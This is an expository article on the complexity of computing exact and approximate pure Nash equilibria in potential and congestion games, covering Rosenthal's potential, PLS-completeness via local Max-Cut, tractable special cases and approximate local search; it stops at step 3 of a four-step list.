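# Approximate and Exact Equilibria in Potential Games: What Can Be Computed Efficiently

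## What is a potential game, and what is an approximate equilibrium?

In a game, each of several players chooses one strategy from their own list, and each player's cost depends on everyone's choices. Some papers use payoffs, which players want to be large, instead of costs; a cost is a payoff with its sign reversed. A *state* consists of one strategy for each player. A state is a *pure Nash equilibrium* if no player can lower their own cost by changing strategy while everyone else keeps theirs. "Pure" means that each player chooses a single strategy instead of picking at random among several.

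Not every game has such a state. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin. The first pays the second if the faces match, and the second pays the first if they differ, so in each of the four states the player who pays would do better by turning their coin over. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has an equilibrium if players may randomise. But some game theorists have criticised randomised strategies, as Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar (2004) point out in *The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria*, so it is natural to ask which games have a pure equilibrium.

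A game is a *potential game* if there is a function that assigns a number to each state such that, whenever a single player changes strategy, the number changes by exactly as much as that player's cost. This function is called the game's *potential function*, or potential, and the players don't need to know it. Every finite potential game has an equilibrium. It has finitely many states, so at least one has the lowest potential, and in that state no player can lower their cost by changing strategy alone, since doing so would lower the potential further.

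### Congestion games and Rosenthal's potential

The definition would be of little use if potentials were rare or hard to spot. Rosenthal (1973), in *A class of games possessing pure-strategy Nash equilibria*, an article of three pages, described a large and practical family of games that all have one. In a *congestion game* there is a set $E$ of resources, such as roads or servers, and each strategy is a set of resources that the player would use. Each resource $e$ has a *latency function* $f_e$, and $f_e(x)$ is the cost that $e$ imposes on each of its users when there are $x$ of them. Write $n_e(S)$ for the number of players who use $e$ in state $S$. A player $i$ who plays the strategy $s_i$ then pays

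$$c_i(S) = \sum_{e \in s_i} f_e(n_e(S)).$$

A player's cost depends on how many others share a resource, not on who they are. When all players have the same list of strategies, the game is *symmetric*.

Rosenthal's potential adds up, for each resource, the latencies at every level of use from one player to the present number:

$$\Phi(S) = \sum_{e \in E} \big( f_e(1) + f_e(2) + \dots + f_e(n_e(S)) \big).$$

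The sum $\Phi$ is a potential because, when one player switches from one set of resources to another, $\Phi$ and that player's cost change by the same amount. On resources in both sets, the number of users stays the same, so neither the player's cost there nor the terms of the sum change. On each resource $e$ that the player leaves, the sum loses its last term, $f_e(n_e)$, which was the player's cost there. On each resource $e$ that the player joins, the sum gains the term $f_e(n_e+1)$, which is the player's new cost there.

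Fabrikant and colleagues give a version of the proof that also suggests a way to picture $\Phi$. Suppose the players arrive one at a time, and each is assigned a fixed cost equal to the latency they meet on arrival. These costs add up to $\Phi$, whatever the order of arrival. We can therefore assume that the player who switches arrived last, so their assigned cost equals their actual current cost.

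An *improvement move* is a player's change of strategy that lowers that player's cost. Each improvement move lowers the potential, so no state can recur, and since there are finitely many states, the moves must end. They can end only in a state where nobody has an improvement move, which is a pure Nash equilibrium. This holds whatever order the players move in, and whether they choose their best option or merely a better one. In the lecture notes *Computing Equilibria in Congestion Games*, Kesselheim (2020) characterizes the pure equilibria without the dynamics, as exactly the local minima of Rosenthal's potential, the states where no single player's switch can reduce the potential.

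In a small example, three players each choose one of two resources, A with latency $x$ and B with latency $2x$. There are eight states, but the latencies depend only on how many players use each resource.

| Players on A | Players on B | Each pays on A | Each pays on B | Potential | Best improvement move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | – | 1+2+3 = 6 | from A to B, paying 2 instead of 3 |
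| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1+2+2 = 5 | none |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1+2+4 = 7 | from B to A, paying 2 instead of 4 |
| 0 | 3 | – | 6 | 2+4+6 = 12 | from B to A, paying 1 instead of 6 |

When all three players are on A, each has cost 3 and the potential is 6. If one player moves to B, that player's cost falls by 1 to 2, and the potential also falls by 1, to 5. The new state is an equilibrium because a second player moving from A to B would have cost 4 instead of 2, and the player on B would have cost 3 instead of 2 after returning to A. There are three such equilibria, one for each choice of the player on B.

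When strategies overlap, one player's saving can be another's loss, and the potential still keeps step with the mover alone. Fabrikant and colleagues illustrate congestion games with three players who travel from S to T through a network with two intermediate points, X and Y. Each road costs each of its users the following:

| Road | One user | Two users | Three users |
|---|---|---|---|
| S to X | 2 | 3 | 5 |
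| X to T | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| S to Y | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Y to T | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| X to Y | 1 | 2 | 8 |

Suppose that Player 1 takes S–X–Y–T, Player 2 takes S–X–T and Player 3 takes S–Y–T. Their costs are 9, 5 and 9, and the potential is 18. If Player 3 switches to S–X–T, her cost drops to 8 and the potential drops to 17. Player 2's cost rises from 5 to 8, and Player 1's falls from 9 to 7. The total cost is still 23 even though the potential fell, so the potential does not measure the players' common welfare. Player 1 then switches to S–Y–T, which lowers her cost to 5 and the potential to 15, and after that no player can do better by switching alone. Caragiannis, Fanelli and colleagues (2018) note in *Efficient computation of approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games* that, with non-negative, non-decreasing latencies, the potential is at least the sum of the current latencies of the resources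 in use, counting each resource once, and at most the players' total cost.

### Every exact potential game is a congestion game

Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley proved in *Potential Games* (1996) that every finite game with an exact potential is isomorphic to a congestion game. This means that one can rename each player's strategies as sets of resources and recover the same costs in every state.

A short construction shows why. When player $i$ alone moves, $c_i$ and $\Phi$ change by the same amount, so $c_i - \Phi$ stays the same. Each player's cost is therefore $\Phi(S)$ plus a remainder that depends only on the other players' strategies, and we can build both parts from resources. For the shared part, $\Phi(S)$, create one resource for every state $T$, and let each player use it exactly when playing their strategy in $T$. All $n$ players use this resource only in state $T$. It costs each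 of them $\Phi(T)$ then and nothing otherwise. For the remainder, create one resource for each player $i$ and each combination of the other players' strategies. Player $i$ always uses it, and any other player uses it unless they are playing their strategy in that combination. It costs $i$ the remainder for that combination when $i$ is the only user, and nothing otherwise.

The latencies in this construction can be negative and can fall as users arrive, whereas most algorithms for congestion games assume latencies that are non-negative and never fall. The construction also needs at least as many resources as the game has states, so it does not give a compact description of the game. Igal Milchtaich's *Representation of Finite Games as Network Congestion Games* contains the corresponding result for players who choose paths in a network. A finite game can be represented this way, with all players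 having equal weight and facing the same road costs, if and only if it has an exact potential.

### Settling for less than an exact equilibrium

In the equilibrium of the three-player game, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. An approximate equilibrium requires only that no player can gain much by doing so, and there are two common ways to measure "much".

The relative measure uses a factor $\rho \geq 1$. A *$\rho$-move* is a change of strategy that reduces the player's cost to less than $1/\rho$ times its current value, and a *$\rho$-approximate equilibrium* is a state in which no player has a $\rho$-move. This means that $c_i(S) \leq \rho \cdot c_i(S')$ for every player $i$ and every state $S'$ that $i$ can reach alone. When $\rho = 1$, this is an exact equilibrium. The state with all three players on A is a 1.5-approximate equilibrium, and 1.5 is the smallest factor for which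 this holds, because the best any player can do is reduce a cost of 3 to 2. The smallest factor is 2 with one player on A and two on B, and 6 with all three on B. The interesting values of $\rho$ are those close to 1, written $\rho = 1+\epsilon$ for a small positive $\epsilon$, and constants such as 2 that don't depend on the size of the game.

A state is an *additive $\epsilon$-equilibrium* if no player can lower their cost by more than $\epsilon$. The state in which all three players choose A is an additive 1-equilibrium.

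The two measures respond differently to changes in the costs that don't affect the players' incentives. Converting the costs of the three-player game from minutes to seconds raises the possible saving from 1 to 60 but leaves the factor at 1.5. Adding a fixed fee of 97 to every player's original cost leaves the saving at 1 but shrinks the factor from 1.5 to 100/99. An additive guarantee therefore means little unless one knows the scale of the costs, and a relative guarantee can look misleadingly strong when a large part of everyone's cost is unavoidable. Chien and Sinclair (2007), in *Convergence to Approximate Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games*, defend the relative version as closer to the way computer scientists usually state approximation guarantees. They also interpret it as players having to pay a percentage of their current cost to switch. *PLS-complete problems with lexicographic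 cost functions* (2025) instead interprets it as players being lazy and switching only when the gain is significant.

Definitions of approximate equilibrium differ slightly, which matters when comparing results. Chien and Sinclair call a state an $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium if no player can reduce their cost below $(1-\epsilon)$ times its current value, which corresponds to $\rho = 1/(1-\epsilon)$. The state with all three on A therefore has $\epsilon = 1/3$. Alexander Skopalik and Berthold Vöcking's *Inapproximability of pure Nash equilibria* also lets a player move when the saving is by a factor of exactly $\alpha$, so under that definition the same state narrowly fails to be a 1.5-approximate equilibrium.

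Researchers study approximate equilibria mainly because of computation time. Caragiannis and colleagues remark that approximate equilibria may also suit practical decisions better than exact ones, because the costs in any model are a little wrong and an approximate equilibrium can tolerate small errors.

### How long does the search take?

An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if the number of steps it takes is at most some fixed polynomial in the length of its input, such as $L^2$ or $5L^3$ for an input of length $L$. This is the usual way to formalize "efficient", and it depends on how the game is given as input. If the input is a table of every player's cost in every state, checking the states one by one finds an equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the table. But a game with fifty players and two strategies each has $2^{50}$ states, more than a quadrillion, so the table would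 be too large to write down. Fabrikant and colleagues conclude that the question makes computational sense only when there are many players and the input gives the costs implicitly.

Congestion games have such a short description. Kesselheim's *Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games* (2020) notes that a game with $n$ players and $m$ resources has latencies given by only $nm$ numbers, but can have up to $2^{nm}$ states. With ten players and ten resources, that is 100 numbers and up to about $10^{30}$ states. The lists of strategies need a compact form too. In a road network, the map and each player's two endpoints replace a list of routes that may be exponentially long.

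If all latencies are whole numbers, each improvement move lowers the potential by at least 1, so Rosenthal's argument shows that the number of moves is at most about $2nm$ times the largest latency. This bound grows exponentially with the number of digits in that latency, so it is not a useful limit relative to the length of the input. For example, a latency of a billion takes only ten digits to write.

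Sequences of improvement moves can be very long. In an example by Kesselheim, a single player crosses a chain of stages, each with two parallel roads. The lower road costs 0, and the upper road costs 1 at one stage, 2 at the next, then 4, 8 and so on. The player starts on all the upper roads and always switches to the route that is cheaper by exactly 1, like a binary counter running down to zero. With 30 stages there are 60 roads and 1,073,741,823 moves. The sequence is this long because the player always makes the smallest improvement, and going straight to the best route would take one move. Larger and more intricate games can have starting states from which every sequence of improvement moves to an equilibrium is exponentially long.

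In other games, every sequence of improvement moves is short. If every strategy consists of a single resource, as in the example with A and B, only the ranking of the latencies matters to the players. We can then replace each latency by its position in the sorted list of all $nm$ values without changing anyone's preferences. The potential built from these positions is at most $n^2m$, so no sequence of improvement moves can be longer than that.

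The example of the timid traveller also suggests how a weaker requirement could help. Suppose that the traveller with 30 stages changes route only for a 1.1-move, one that brings the cost below the old cost divided by 1.1. The cost starts just above a billion and each move divides it by more than 1.1, so it reaches zero after at most 219 moves. This argument fails with several players, because one player's move can raise the cost that another has just cut, as happened to Player 2 in the network from S to T.

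These games always have a stable state, but reaching one in reasonable time can be hard. Fabrikant and colleagues proved that finding an exact equilibrium is in general as hard as any local search problem (PLS-complete), and *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan, 2026) gives strong evidence that allowing randomised strategies does not remove the difficulty. Since we cannot expect to find exact equilibria efficiently, the question is whether an efficient method can find a state in which nobody can gain more than a factor of $1+\epsilon$, or 2, or 100, by switching strategy.

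## Why is an exact equilibrium believed to be hard to find?

The pure equilibria of a congestion game are the local minima of Rosenthal's potential, so looking for one is a case of *local search*. A local search algorithm starts from some solution and repeatedly moves to a better *neighbour*, a solution that differs from the current one by one small change, until no neighbour is better. Programmers have long planned delivery rounds this way, replacing two legs of the tour with two others whenever that improves it. In practice the search usually stops after a reasonable time. Johnson, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (1988), in *How Easy Is Local Search?*, asked whether it must always do so, and defined a class of problems to make the question precise.

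### Polynomial local search

The class is called PLS, for polynomial local search. A problem in PLS has a finite set of solutions for each instance, a whole-number cost for each solution, and a set of neighbours for each solution. The length of a solution must be at most polynomial in the length of the instance. Three polynomial-time algorithms must also exist:

- Algorithm A takes an instance and produces some solution to start from.
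- Algorithm B takes an instance and a candidate, checks that the candidate is a solution, and computes its cost.
- Algorithm C takes a solution and either produces a neighbour with a better cost or reports that there is none.

The task is to find a *local optimum*, a solution for which C reports no better neighbour. Any local optimum will do.

Finding a pure equilibrium of a congestion game fits this definition. Algorithm A gives every player an arbitrary strategy, and B computes Rosenthal's potential. Algorithm C checks each player in turn for an improvement move. If the input lists the strategies, C compares them one by one. In a road network a player may have exponentially many routes, but C can set each road's length to the latency the player would meet there, given the other players' routes, and run a shortest-path algorithm. Any improvement move lowers the potential by the same amount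 as it lowers the player's total latency.

Each of these steps is fast, but the definition does not limit the number of steps. If the costs take only polynomially many values, repeated use of C must end in polynomial time, because every step improves the cost. However, Rosenthal's potential can take exponentially many values.

### Comparing problems by translation

Johnson and colleagues used *PLS-reductions* to show that one local search problem is at least as hard as another. A PLS-reduction from a problem $L$ to a problem $K$ consists of two polynomial-time functions $f$ and $g$. The function $f$ turns each instance $x$ of $L$ into an instance $f(x)$ of $K$, and $g$ turns solutions of $f(x)$ back into solutions of $x$. Every local optimum of $f(x)$ must become a local optimum of $x$ under $g$. A fast algorithm for $K$ then gives a fast algorithm for $L$, which translates the instance with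 $f$, solves it, and translates the answer back with $g$. A problem in PLS is *PLS-complete* if every problem in PLS has a PLS-reduction to it, so a polynomial-time algorithm for one complete problem would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in PLS.

The first problem shown to be PLS-complete was FLIP. An instance is a Boolean circuit, a solution is a string of input bits, and the cost is the circuit's output read as a binary number. Two solutions are neighbours if they differ in exactly one bit. A circuit can carry out any polynomial-time computation, including algorithm B of any other problem in PLS, so it's easy to build a circuit that computes the right costs. The difficulty is that a better neighbour in the other problem may differ from the current solution in many bits, whereas FLIP changes one bit at a time.

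Johnson and colleagues got around this by making the input hold two copies of a solution and two marker bits. They chose the costs so that local search can move from a solution $u$ to its better neighbour $w$ by rewriting the second copy as $w$ one bit at a time, setting the markers, rewriting the first copy to match, and clearing the markers. Each flip lowers the cost a little, and all other strings have costs so high that none is a local optimum.

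The Kernighan–Lin algorithm tries long chains of swaps to divide the vertices of a weighted graph into two equal halves with little weight between them. A reduction from FLIP shows that finding a division this algorithm cannot improve is PLS-complete. *Complexity of Local Search for Euclidean Clustering Problem* (2023) contrasts this theorem with the algorithm's good record in practice.

In *Simple Local Search Problems That Are Hard to Solve*, Schäffer and Yannakakis (1991) proved that a series of problems whose neighbours differ by a single swap or flip are complete. About three years earlier, Johnson and colleagues had doubted that problems this simple could be complete. If the only allowed change is to swap one pair of vertices, checking whether a division is locally optimal takes very little memory, and they expected algorithm C to need the full power of polynomial time in a complete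 problem.

### From a weighted graph to a congestion game

*Local Max-Cut* is the most useful of these problems for game theory. An instance is a graph with a positive weight on each edge. A solution, or *cut*, puts each vertex on the left or the right, and its value is the total weight of the edges between the two sides. The neighbours of a cut are the cuts obtained by moving one vertex to the other side. Finding a cut of greatest value is NP-hard. Local Max-Cut requires only a cut that no single move improves, but even finding one of these is PLS-complete.

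Any such graph can be turned into a congestion game whose equilibria are its locally maximal cuts:

1. Each vertex becomes a player.
2. Each edge, with weight $w$, becomes two resources, a left one and a right one. Both have the latency $f(x) = w(x-1)$, so a resource is free for a single user and costs $w$ to each of two users.
3. Each player has two strategies: to use the left resources of all the edges at their vertex, or to use the right resources of all those edges.

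Two players joined by an edge share a resource exactly when they choose the same side, so a player's cost is the total weight of the uncut edges at their vertex. Each resource contributes $f(1) = 0$ to the potential if it has one user and $f(1) + f(2) = w$ if it has two. The potential is therefore the total weight of the uncut edges, which equals the total weight of the graph minus the value of the cut. A player lowers their cost by changing sides exactly when the move increases the value of the cut, so a state is an equilibrium if and only if its cut is locally maximal.

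Take a triangle with vertices $a$, $b$ and $c$ and weights $ab = 3$, $bc = 2$ and $ac = 1$. The game has eight states but only four different cuts, since swapping left and right changes no player's cost.

| Cut | Cost to $a$ | Cost to $b$ | Cost to $c$ | Potential | Improvement moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all three together | 4 | 5 | 3 | 6 | any player can leave |
| $c$ alone | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | $a$ joins $c$ (3 to 1), or $b$ joins $c$ (3 to 2) |
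| $a$ alone | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | $c$ joins $a$ (2 to 1) |
| $b$ alone | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | none |

If all three start on the left and $b$ moves to the right, $b$'s cost falls from 5 to 0 and the potential falls from 6 to 1. Only the edge $ac$ is then uncut. Joining $b$ would raise $a$'s cost from 1 to 3 and $c$'s cost from 1 to 2, so the state is an equilibrium. In this example, every other order of moves ends at the same cut, which is the best one.

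In larger graphs an equilibrium need not be the best cut. Suppose all four edges of a square have weight 1, and two adjacent corners are on one side of the cut and the other two are on the other. Each corner then has one cut edge and one uncut edge, so moving it gains nothing. This equilibrium has a cut of value 2, but putting opposite corners on the same side would cut all four edges.

The construction is a PLS-reduction in which $f$ maps a local Max-Cut instance to a congestion game, and $g$ maps the players' strategies to the cut they define. A polynomial-time algorithm for finding equilibria of congestion games would therefore solve local Max-Cut in polynomial time and, because local Max-Cut is PLS-complete, every other problem in PLS.

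### How simple can a hard game be?

The players in a Max-Cut game have different strategies, and the latency $w(x-1)$ has a negative constant term. Much of the hardness remains in games without such features.

Fabrikant and colleagues proved the first hardness result for congestion games by starting from a close relative of local Max-Cut in which weights belong to groups of up to three vertices. A group's weight $w$ counts towards the value unless all the group's members are on the same side. Each group of three again becomes two resources. Each resource costs nothing when it has at most two users and costs each user $w$ when it has three.

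They then made the game symmetric. They gave each player a tag, a new resource that costs nothing for one user and an enormous amount for two or more. They added player $i$'s tag to each of player $i$'s strategies and let everyone choose from the combined list. In an equilibrium, no two players use the same tag. If two did, some other tag would be unused, because there are as many tags as players, and either of the two would gain by switching to a strategy with the unused tag. So exactly one player chooses from each original player's list, and removing the tags gives an equilibrium of the original game.

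Proving hardness for road networks was much more difficult. In a network, players can combine the beginning of one intended route with the end of another, and the resulting equilibria might not correspond to any cut. Fabrikant and colleagues set the latencies so that every such detour takes longer than the intended routes, and had to check this against the details of Schäffer and Yannakakis's construction. Their result holds for networks in which players have different origins and destinations. *On the Impact of Combinatorial Structure on Congestion Games* (Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking, 2006) gives a much simpler proof that also covers two-way roads and linear latencies.

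Linear latencies are enough, because local Max-Cut can also be encoded as a slightly different game. Each edge of weight $w$ becomes a resource with latency $w \cdot x$. A player $v$ can be "in", using the resources of all the edges at $v$, or "out", using a private resource with latency $\tfrac{3}{2} W_v \cdot x$, where $W_v$ is the total weight of the edges at $v$. A player who is in has total latency $W_v$ plus the weight of their edges to other players who are in. Being in therefore gives a lower latency than being out exactly when those edges make up less than half of $W_v$. This is again the rule in local Max-Cut, where the best side for a vertex is the one to which it has less edge weight.

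Games can also be hard when each player conflicts with few others, or when there are few players. Local Max-Cut remains PLS-complete on graphs where no vertex has more than five edges, so the Max-Cut game is hard even if each player shares resources with at most five others. Ackermann and Skopalik (2008), in *Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria in Player-Specific Network Congestion Games*, studied road networks in which each player may use only certain roads, as when a city bars lorries from narrow streets. Finding an equilibrium in these games is PLS-complete even with three players. Ackermann and Skopalik could not settle whether this also holds for some fixed number of players when everyone may use every road.

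PLS also covers games well beyond congestion games, including those with a *general* potential, which only has to fall by some amount whenever a player makes an improvement move. Fabrikant and colleagues showed that for every problem in PLS there is a family of such games whose pure equilibria are exactly the problem's local optima. Roughly, each player controls one symbol of the solution, and a short series of moves by different players carries out one step of the local search. Finding a pure equilibrium in these games is therefore equivalent to local search.

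### Starting states far from every equilibrium

A PLS-reduction compares only the end points of a search. Schäffer and Yannakakis introduced *tight* reductions to compare the routes to those end points as well. Ganian, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *A Parameterized-Complexity Framework for Finding Local Optima*, restate the definition using the *transition graph*, which has a vertex for each solution and an arrow from each solution to each of its better neighbours.

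A reduction is tight if some set of solutions of the new instance, here called milestones, has three properties. First, every local optimum of the new instance is a milestone. Second, for every solution of the old instance, one can quickly construct a milestone that translates back to it. Third, whenever a path in the new transition graph leads from one milestone to another with no milestone in between, the two translate back to the same solution or to solutions joined by a single arrow in the old graph.

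These conditions ensure that the reduction does not shorten improving paths. Consider any improving path in the new instance from the milestone for an old solution $s$ to a local optimum. The milestones along it translate to an improving path from $s$ to a local optimum of the old instance, and each step of the old path corresponds to at least one step of the new one. So if every improving path from $s$ to a local optimum is exponentially long in the old instance, every such path from the milestone for $s$ is exponentially long in the new one.

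In Local Max-Cut, some graphs have cuts from which every sequence of improving flips to a local optimum is exponentially long. The states of the Max-Cut game are the cuts, and its improvement moves are the improving flips, so some congestion games have starting states from which every sequence of improvement moves to an equilibrium is exponentially long. Fabrikant and colleagues showed that the same holds for symmetric games and for networks with different origins and destinations. The traveller with 30 stages could reach an equilibrium by a shorter sequence of moves, but in these games no shorter sequence exists, even if a coordinator with unlimited foresight decides who moves and where. This result doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture.

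It also limits only methods that follow the players' moves. An algorithm could find an equilibrium another way, and Johnson and colleagues pointed to linear programming as a precedent. This problem, maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints, belongs to PLS. The simplex method solves it by walking from corner to corner of the permitted region, and most known rules for choosing the next corner take exponentially many steps on some inputs. The ellipsoid method runs in polynomial time and visits no corner except the last.

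Finding the equilibrium that players would reach from their current position can be harder than finding any equilibrium. Johnson and colleagues give an example from local search. The search runs through the $2^n$ ways to assign true or false to the $n$ variables of a logical formula, numbered from $2^n - 1$ down to 0. Each assignment has one neighbour, the next one down. An assignment that satisfies the formula has cost 0, and any other has a cost equal to its own number. Starting from the top, the search stops at the first satisfying assignment it meets, or at number 0 if there is none. We can assume that number 0 does not satisfy the formula, since this is easy to check. Predicting where the search stops is therefore as hard as deciding whether a formula can be satisfied, even though one local optimum, number 0, is known from the start.

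Congestion games have the same gap between the two tasks. Fabrikant and colleagues proved that finding an equilibrium reachable from a given state is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with polynomial memory and unlimited time. Ganian and colleagues proved, under a standard conjecture about problems with a small parameter, that for several local search problems, finding the improving steps to a local optimum can be hard even when only a few are needed.

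### Games that can be solved exactly

Some classes of congestion games escape these results, for quite different reasons.

**Networks with one origin and one destination.** If all players travel between the same two points and latencies never fall as users arrive, Fabrikant and colleagues find an equilibrium with an algorithm for *minimum-cost flow*, the problem of sending a given number of units through a network at the lowest total cost. They replace each road by $n$ parallel lanes, where $n$ is the number of players. Each lane has room for one player, and the lanes have fixed costs $f_e(1), f_e(2), \dots, f_e(n)$. A minimum-cost flow fills the lowest-cost lanes first, so sending $x$ players along a road costs $f_e(1) + \dots + f_e(x)$ in total, which is the road's contribution to Rosenthal's potential. The flow therefore minimises the potential over all states. A global minimum is also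 a local minimum, so the flow is an equilibrium.

In the network from S to T in the previous section, the cheapest lanes for a first traveller run along S–X–T and cost 4. A second traveller can take S–Y–T for 5, and a third can take the second lanes along S–X–T for 6. The costs add up to 15, which is the potential of the equilibrium that the players reached by their own moves. In general, the algorithm must also be able to reroute earlier travellers as later ones arrive.

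The method can fail when players have different origins and destinations, because a flow gives the number of players on each road but not who they are. The minimum-cost flow might send a player from one player's origin to another's destination. The tags that made a general game symmetric fail in a network for a similar reason, since a player could enter by one player's tagged road and leave by another's. A common origin alone is enough, because every unit of flow then starts in the right place and only the number arriving at each destination matters.

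**Matroid games.** Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking proved that players reach an equilibrium quickly if each player's strategies are the bases of a *matroid*. For example, the bases can be all sets of exactly $k$ servers, or all the ways to connect the points of a network without a loop. The bases of a matroid all have the same size, and given any two bases $B$ and $B^*$, we can pair the resources found only in $B^*$ with those found only in $B$ so that replacing any one resource of $B^*$ by its partner gives another base.

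Suppose a player lowers its cost by moving from $B$ to a best response $B^*$. In each pair, the resource in $B^*$ costs no more than its partner in $B$, since otherwise swapping that one pair back would improve on $B^*$. The move therefore consists of single exchanges that never raise the player's cost, and at least one lowers it. Now replace each latency by its position in the sorted list of all $nm$ values, as in games where every strategy is a single resource. No exchange raises the position and at least one lowers it, so the potential built from positions falls by at least 1 with every such move. If each strategy has $r$ resources, this potential is at most $n^2 m r$, so there are at most $n^2 m r$ moves.

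The players must choose best responses, because a merely better strategy might combine a large saving on one resource with a small loss on another, and the positions could then rise. Routes through a network don't have the exchange property, because replacing a single road usually breaks the route.

When the number $m$ of resources is fixed, any sequence of improvement moves reaches an exact equilibrium in a number of steps polynomial in the number $n$ of players, whatever the latencies. The potential depends only on how many players use each resource, and there are at most $(n+1)^m$ combinations of these counts. Each move lowers the potential, so no combination can occur twice.

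Simple weights also make an equilibrium easier to find. In a Max-Cut game where all edges have weight 1, each improving move cuts at least one more edge, so local search takes at most as many moves as there are edges. *Finding One Local Optimum Is Easy* (2025) starts from the observation that a second local optimum may be harder to find in this unweighted case. Ganian and colleagues extended the easy case to weights that may be huge but take only $k$ different values, with a running time polynomial in the size of the graph times a factor that depends only on $k$. The hard games need many different weights on very different scales.

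Finding an equilibrium does not require minimising the potential over all states. *Minimizing Rosenthal's Potential in Monotone Congestion Games* (Bilò, Fanelli and colleagues, 2024) examines when this minimisation can be done efficiently for latencies that never fall. It takes polynomial time if each strategy is a single resource, and also in symmetric games whose strategies contain at most two resources. It is NP-hard with two resources per strategy in general, and with three even in symmetric games. These hardness results don't imply that equilibria are hard to find. In the Max-Cut game with all weights equal to 1, short improvement paths lead to an equilibrium, although finding the best state means solving unweighted Max-Cut, which is NP-hard.

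Kleer and Schäfer found a common reason why several of these minimisation problems are easy. In matroid games and network games with a common origin, among others, one can first choose the best number of users for each resource. These numbers can always be split into one permitted strategy for each player.

### What supports the belief in hardness

Nobody has proved that PLS-complete problems lack polynomial-time algorithms, and a proof would also show that P and NP are different. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time, and NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Every problem in PLS is a search for something easy to recognise, because Algorithm C can quickly check any proposed local optimum. Johnson and colleagues noted that if P were equal to NP, all such searches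 would take polynomial time.

The usual substitute for such a proof is to show that a problem is NP-hard, which here would mean that a fast way to find equilibria gives a fast way to solve everything in NP. Johnson and colleagues gave a reason not to expect this. Suppose a polynomial-time algorithm could decide whether a logical formula is satisfiable by calling a subroutine that finds equilibria. For any unsatisfiable formula, a record of the algorithm's run, including the equilibrium returned by each call, would then be a short proof that the formula is unsatisfiable. Anyone could check the proof by repeating the ordinary steps and using algorithm C to check each equilibrium. The argument works because an equilibrium always exists, so the subroutine never has to answer "there is none", which would be hard to check. An NP-hard problem in PLS would therefore imply NP = coNP, which most researchers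 think is false.

The remaining evidence is the number of PLS-complete problems, since a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them would give one for all. Besides the games above, they include local search for travelling-salesman tours, satisfiability with weighted clauses and set cover. Such an algorithm would also solve linear programming, and Johnson and colleagues concluded that it would have to be at least as clever as the ellipsoid method. In 1988 they nevertheless saw no natural conjecture about whether local search is easy, partly because local optima were so easy to find in practice. In 2026 Ganian and colleagues described the hardness of PLS-complete problems as widely believed.

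There is less evidence for this belief than for the belief that P and NP differ. A fast algorithm for an NP-complete problem would make P equal to NP, with consequences throughout computer science. According to Ganian and colleagues, it is a long-standing open problem whether a fast algorithm for a PLS-complete problem would cause any comparable collapse among classes of yes-or-no questions. The evidence also concerns the worst case, so it does not establish whether games with slightly random latencies are hard.

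AI systems solved many famous open problems in 2026, but this question is still open. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a 3 December post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow ranks P versus NP as the biggest open problem in mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof. He does not expect to live to see it settled by people or machines. A proof that local search is hard cannot come before a proof that P and NP differ. A fast algorithm for local Max-Cut could come sooner, since it would not decide whether P equals NP.

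Researchers treat PLS-completeness as a reason to look for something other than an exact pure equilibrium. *Compensation Design* (Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2026) studies a platform that divides a fixed budget among contributors according to the value each one adds, while each contributor decides whether taking part is worth the cost. The game always has a pure equilibrium, but the paper proves that finding one is PLS-complete. Partly for that reason, it extends its guarantees on the platform's value to the outcomes contributors reach by following simple learning rules, whether or not those outcomes are pure equilibria.

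## Why is a nearly minimal potential not enough?

An exact equilibrium is a local minimum of the potential, so a natural relaxation is to stop the search once no single move can lower the potential by much. The search then takes only polynomial time, but when it stops, some player may still be able to cut their own cost to a hundredth of its current value.

### Skipping moves that barely lower the potential

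Suppose that all latencies are non-negative whole numbers. Choose a small positive $\epsilon$, and allow a move only if it divides the potential by more than $1+\epsilon$. If the potential starts at $\Phi_0$ and its minimum is $\Phi_{\min} > 0$, the number of moves is less than

$$\frac{\ln(\Phi_0/\Phi_{\min})}{\ln(1+\epsilon)} \approx \frac{1}{\epsilon}\,\ln\frac{\Phi_0}{\Phi_{\min}}.$$

If the minimum potential is 0, the bound uses 1 in its place and adds one move. The logarithm in the bound grows only with the number of digits in the latencies. With ten players, ten resources and latencies of up to a billion, the potential is at most $10^{11}$, so for $\epsilon = 0.01$ the search ends after at most 2,545 moves, compared with a limit of $10^{11}$ for unrestricted improvement moves.

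Orlin, Punnen and Schulz (2004), in *Approximate Local Search in Combinatorial Optimization*, introduced the term *$\epsilon$-local optimum* for the kind of solution this search finds, one whose cost is at most $1+\epsilon$ times the cost of each of its neighbours. In an example from Clemente and Prokopyev (2025), *On Local Search in Bilevel Mixed-Integer Linear Programming*, a leader removes one vertex from a weighted graph, and a follower then picks the heaviest group of mutually connected vertices that remain. The leader wants that group to be light. Removing the best vertex leaves a group of weight 220 and removing another leaves 221, so the second choice is not a local optimum but is a $\tfrac{1}{220}$-local optimum.

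The simple rule requires a way to find a neighbour that is better by a factor of $1+\epsilon$ whenever one exists. This is easy in a congestion game, where we can compute each player's best response and how much it lowers the potential. In other problems a solution can have exponentially many neighbours, and the available search procedure may return any better one, even if it is better by only one unit. Orlin and colleagues round the costs so that even the smallest improvement in the rounded costs is large enough.

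Suppose that a solution selects some of $N$ items, each with a non-negative whole-number cost, and that the solution's cost is the sum of theirs. The method has four steps:

1. Let $K$ be the cost of the current solution, and set $q = \dfrac{\epsilon K}{2N(1+\epsilon)}$. (If $K = 0$, stop, because no solution is cheaper.)
2. Round each item's cost up to a multiple of $q$.
3. Run ordinary local search with the rounded costs, moving to any better neighbour.
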